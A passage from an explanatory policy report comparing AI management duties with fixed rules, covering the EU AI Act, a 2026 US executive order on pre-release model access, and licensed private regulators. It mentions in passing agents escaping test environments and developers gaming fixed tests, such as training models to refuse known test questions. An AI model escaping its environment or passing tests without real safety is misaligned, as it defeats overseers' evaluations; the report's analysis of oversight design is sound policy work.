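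Chaturvedi and colleagues also found no shared measures of accountability. Technical researchers measure false statements and bias, while governance researchers measure neither the quality of human oversight nor whether people who are harmed get a remedy. Many studies call for human oversight without specifying who should review a system, what evidence they should see, or whether they can overrule it. Without those details, one company's oversight is hard to compare with another's.

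The newest laws are too recent for anyone to have measured a lasting effect on harm, and some are not yet in force. The argument that they will reduce harm therefore relies mainly on analogy with other industries.

Researchers could start with narrow products such as tumour detectors. An independent laboratory could keep a hidden set of scans and run every new version of several companies' detectors on it, before and after some of the companies adopt ISO/IEC 42001. If the miss rate fell further at those companies than at the others, that would be good evidence that the standard helps, though companies that chose to adopt it might have improved anyway. A regulator could largely solve that problem by phasing in a mandatory system and choosing at random which companies start first.

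Too few developers build the most capable models for such a comparison to reveal much. Researchers could instead count events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as evaluations that a developer promised but did not run, safeguards missing at release, or agents that escape their test environments. They would have to choose these measures carefully. Counting how often a chatbot is rude would produce plenty of data but could mislead executives about the risk of a catastrophe, as the low injury rate misled managers at Texas City.

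## How do management duties compare with prescriptive rules?

The studies of juice, chemicals and workplace safety tested whether management systems helped, but not whether a fixed rule for the same hazard would have helped more. Anyone choosing between the two for AI therefore has to rely mostly on argument.

Coglianese and Crum argue for management duties. They liken prescriptive rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on a path that someone laid out in advance. A management duty is more like a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

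1. AI systems vary greatly in their design, their uses and the harms they can cause.
2. They change quickly.
3. Developers know more about them than regulators do.
4. Regulators therefore cannot write fixed rules that fit, and the rules they do write will miss harms or block useful products.

One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable. A hiring program could still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race. The ban could also backfire if it stopped the developer from checking how its program treats different racial groups.

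A badly chosen rule can fail, but whether fixed rules for AI will generally fail depends on the three premises, which hold better for some systems than for others.

### Is AI too varied?

No single design rule would suit the whole AI industry, because products such as a tumour detector, a film recommender and a car's braking system have little in common. But a regulator can write a separate rule for each, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) accept in *Regulating Multifunctionality* for tools with a single function.

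A general-purpose model has been compared to a Swiss army knife that can reshape its own blades. Suppose a restaurant uses such a model to take orders. Testing whether the right orders reach the kitchen might be enough. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergies, a wrong answer could kill a customer, and the original test would not have covered that risk.

The most capable models have many different uses, but very few companies make them. These companies mostly train the same broad type of neural network, in similar stages, and sell it for similar work. Officials could get to know each company, which was never possible with thousands of food plants. A rule on how these developers test or secure their models could therefore be quite specific, even if a rule covering every use could not.

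Regulators also do not need to foresee every use to ban one. As Coglianese and Crum mention, airport rules keep almost all knives out of passenger cabins, although knives have countless legitimate uses. The rule works because the setting is well defined and passengers lose little by packing their knives in checked luggage. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be more burdensome, since vaccine researchers ask some of the same questions, but the model's unrelated uses, such as writing poetry, would not affect the ban.

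### Do fixed rules age too quickly?

Rules about methods often go out of date sooner than rules about outcomes. If a law requires a particular filter, the filter may be useless as soon as users find a way around it. A rule such as "Do not help anyone make a pandemic virus" will make as much sense in ten years as it does now, although officials will need new tests to find out whether models comply.

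Legislators can let an agency update the technical details, as New York has partly done. This helps, but an agency may need a year to change a rule, and a developer can release several models in that time.

The plans that developers write under a management duty go out of date, as prescriptive rules do, even though the wording of the duty does not. Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulators to enforce regular updates to these plans.

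### Does knowing more make a developer act?

Developers know far more than officials about their own data, training and test results, but Coglianese and Crum note that models often surprise their own developers. Governments may also know more than developers about some threats. An intelligence agency might know which pathogens a hostile group has tried to obtain but be unable to tell the developer.

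Understanding the risks is also of little use unless a firm has a reason to act on them. Coglianese and Crum write that firms are better placed than regulators to understand the risks, "assuming they have the right incentives", and much of their case depends on that assumption.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and reduces the probability of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 1,000. It prevents an expected $100 million of damage, so it is well worth buying. But the company can lose at most $5 billion, because any larger court award would bankrupt it. The safeguard therefore saves the company an expected $5 million, less than its $20 million cost.

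A company that cared only about its own losses would refuse to buy the safeguard, even if it fully understood the risk. Many managers care about more than their company's losses, and a reputation for safety is worth money. Still, a regulator who relies on a developer's judgement needs a way to make the developer care about harm to other people.

### The case for fixed rules

A management duty usually lets the developer decide how much risk to impose on everyone else. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) criticised the proposed AI Act for this reason, saying it contained no policy choices about what level of risk was acceptable. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, was then an adviser to OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a founder of Anthropic. They contrasted the proposal with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which forbids large platforms from ranking their own products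 above competitors'. Legislators made that choice, and voters can hold them responsible for it.

This objection is strong because a better chatbot may not be worth a slightly higher risk of a pandemic, and an engineering team has no special authority to decide whether it is. The final AI Act answers the objection only in part, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk as far as technically feasible.

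Competition can make matters worse. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to test a model for another month or release it immediately. The table shows their hypothetical profits, in millions of dollars.

| | B tests | B releases immediately |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| **A releases immediately** | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

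A and B each earn more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does. So both skip the tests and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. A rule that makes both test for a month leaves them better off, while a duty that lets each company choose how long to test does not change the outcome. The profits would be different if customers paid enough extra for a well-tested model, as a hospital might.

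Fixed rules are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company ran a month of tests without judging whether its plan was good enough.

### How defenders of flexibility reply

Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules. They suggest that a regulation could require a chatbot to offer information about a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves. In that case, both the risk and a good response are well specified. They would combine such rules with a management duty to look for other problems. Supporters of fixed rules need a similar duty too, because legislators cannot ban a hazard that nobody has thought of.

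They also warn that a company can falsify its results on fixed tests, or find ways to score well without doing much about the underlying problem.

Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators can respond to weak plans with tighter oversight. If a system has leaked sensitive information before, for example, regulators could require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or official approval of the developer's plan. Coglianese and Crum concede that without active oversight, companies may "go through the motions". Regulators would therefore need money, technical staff and the power to inspect.

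This reply weakens their third premise. An official who can reject a plan as inadequate must know roughly what an adequate one looks like. Judging a plan is easier than writing a rule from scratch, because the official can compare several developers' plans and ask the developer with the weakest plan why it does less than the others. But an official who knows that much could often make the better practice a fixed minimum for everyone.

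The two sides are therefore closer than the metaphors suggest. They disagree mainly about how soon regulators will know enough to set minimums and what should happen until then.

### Four ways to control one hazard

Suppose a government wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. It could choose among four designs:

- **A prescribed safeguard.** Every developer must run a second program that screens conversations and blocks answers about a list of dangerous pathogens.
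- **A maximum failure rate.** A model may give useful help in response to no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests in a government test.
- **A management duty.** Each developer must work out how its model could help an attacker, set a limit, test the model, add safeguards and watch for misuse.
- **Permission before release.** An agency examines each model and decides whether the developer may release it.

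| Design | What must the regulator know? | How could a developer evade it? | How fast does it age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed safeguard | Which safeguard works, and which pathogens to list | Install a screening program that blocks very little | Within months, as users find ways around it |
| Maximum failure rate | What attackers would ask, and which answers would help them | Train the model to refuse the test questions | The questions quickly, the limit slowly |
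| Management duty | Whether a plan is good enough | Set a lenient limit, or test half-heartedly | The duty slowly, each plan quickly |
| Permission before release | Whether each new model is safe enough | Change the model after approval, or use it only internally | The power slowly, the criteria quickly |

The prescribed safeguard is the easiest to inspect but also the narrowest. It could miss a question about an unlisted relative of a listed virus. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the screening program.

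A maximum failure rate gives the developer a reason to make its safeguards work. Officials would have to keep the test questions secret and replace them often. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need to ask about 3,000 questions and see no failures.

Even that rate may be too high. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that someone who tried 1,000 times would succeed at least once is

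$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Attempts on a real model are not independent, since a user can learn from each refusal. But the calculation still shows why a developer also has to detect persistent users and suspend their accounts. A management duty can cover this without a separate rule if the developer's plan includes monitoring.

Requiring permission before release is most useful when a mistake would be irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy. If people can use the model only through the company's website, the developer can add safeguards later, so requiring permission helps less. It also demands more work from officials than the other designs do, because they must decide on every model. Each week they take delays the model's benefits as well as its harms.

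For this hazard, a combination looks better than any of the four alone. A secret test could set a minimum for every developer, and a management duty could deal with dangers the test does not cover. An agency could then examine only the models that come close to failing or whose parameters the developer plans to publish.

### Bans in the AI Act

The EU AI Act already combines management duties and outside assessments with bans on certain practices, which are set out in Article 5. The bans have applied since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion for a banned practice, more than twice the maximum for neglecting its quality management system.

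Some of the bans are fairly clear. A company may not build a facial recognition database by collecting people's photographs indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. An authority can enforce this by finding out where the photographs came from. Employers also may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Other bans require more judgement. The ban on manipulation applies only if a technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority would have to show how people would have behaved without the technique. Hadfield and Clark pointed out that commentators on the proposed Act had found that this ban prohibited less than it appeared to. A ban is therefore easy to enforce only if legislators can describe the conduct precisely.

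None of the bans covers dangerous biological help. The Act leaves that to the management duties on models with systemic risk.

### Government access before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

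Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune). The government then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

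OpenAI limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

#### Is this a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing in practice. Conner used the same term in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as a de facto preapproval regime in June, so the criticism comes from more than one political camp.

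The description fits what happened in June and July. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its main product has good reason to agree to a "request". But the order did not legally create a licence. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress to create one. Officials can therefore stop a release only where they have some other power, such as export controls.

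A developer willing to take that risk can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) similarly argues that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

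The order defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported a further exemption for these open models in August. The exemption spares smaller developers some work, but it would be a mistake if one of the exempt models were dangerous, because its developer could not recall it after release.

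#### Rules that nobody can read

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

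Some secrecy makes sense, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Tech Policy Press suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether officials will review their models.

Without published criteria, officials can also favour one company over another. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but notes that Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

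AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to government approval more generally. It argues that standards developed through practice adapt better, and that licensing tends to protect established companies from new ones. Requiring a licence for every chatbot could well have that effect. The objection is much weaker for a licence that applies only to the few most capable models, whose developers already spend enormous sums on training.

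### Could governments license private regulators?

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to write the detailed rules, monitor their clients and penalise violations. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators.

The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but each would have to achieve the outcome the government set to keep its licence. This is the main difference from ISO certification, where the certification body is not held responsible for its clients' accidents. Hadfield and Clark hope competition would also encourage investment in better tools, such as software that analyses data from cars to detect dangerous driving before it causes a crash.

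A single private regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a company could sell in all of them without learning a new set of rules for each. Each country would still set its own required outcome.

The proposal addresses two weaknesses of management duties. Elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies would no longer write their own rules. However, companies would still choose and pay the firms that supervise them, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as failures of similar arrangements. They respond that governments must check the results and be willing to revoke licences.

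For tumour detectors, an agency could count how many tumours each private regulator's clients miss and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might then need to supervise only 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

Using private regulators would work much less well for the most capable models. With so few developers, each regulator might have only two or three clients and could not afford to lose one. The government would save little effort, because it would have almost as many regulators to supervise as developers. Catastrophes are also too rare to judge the regulators by, so the government would have to set limits on something it can measure, such as the failure rate in a secret test, and would need its own experts to design that test.
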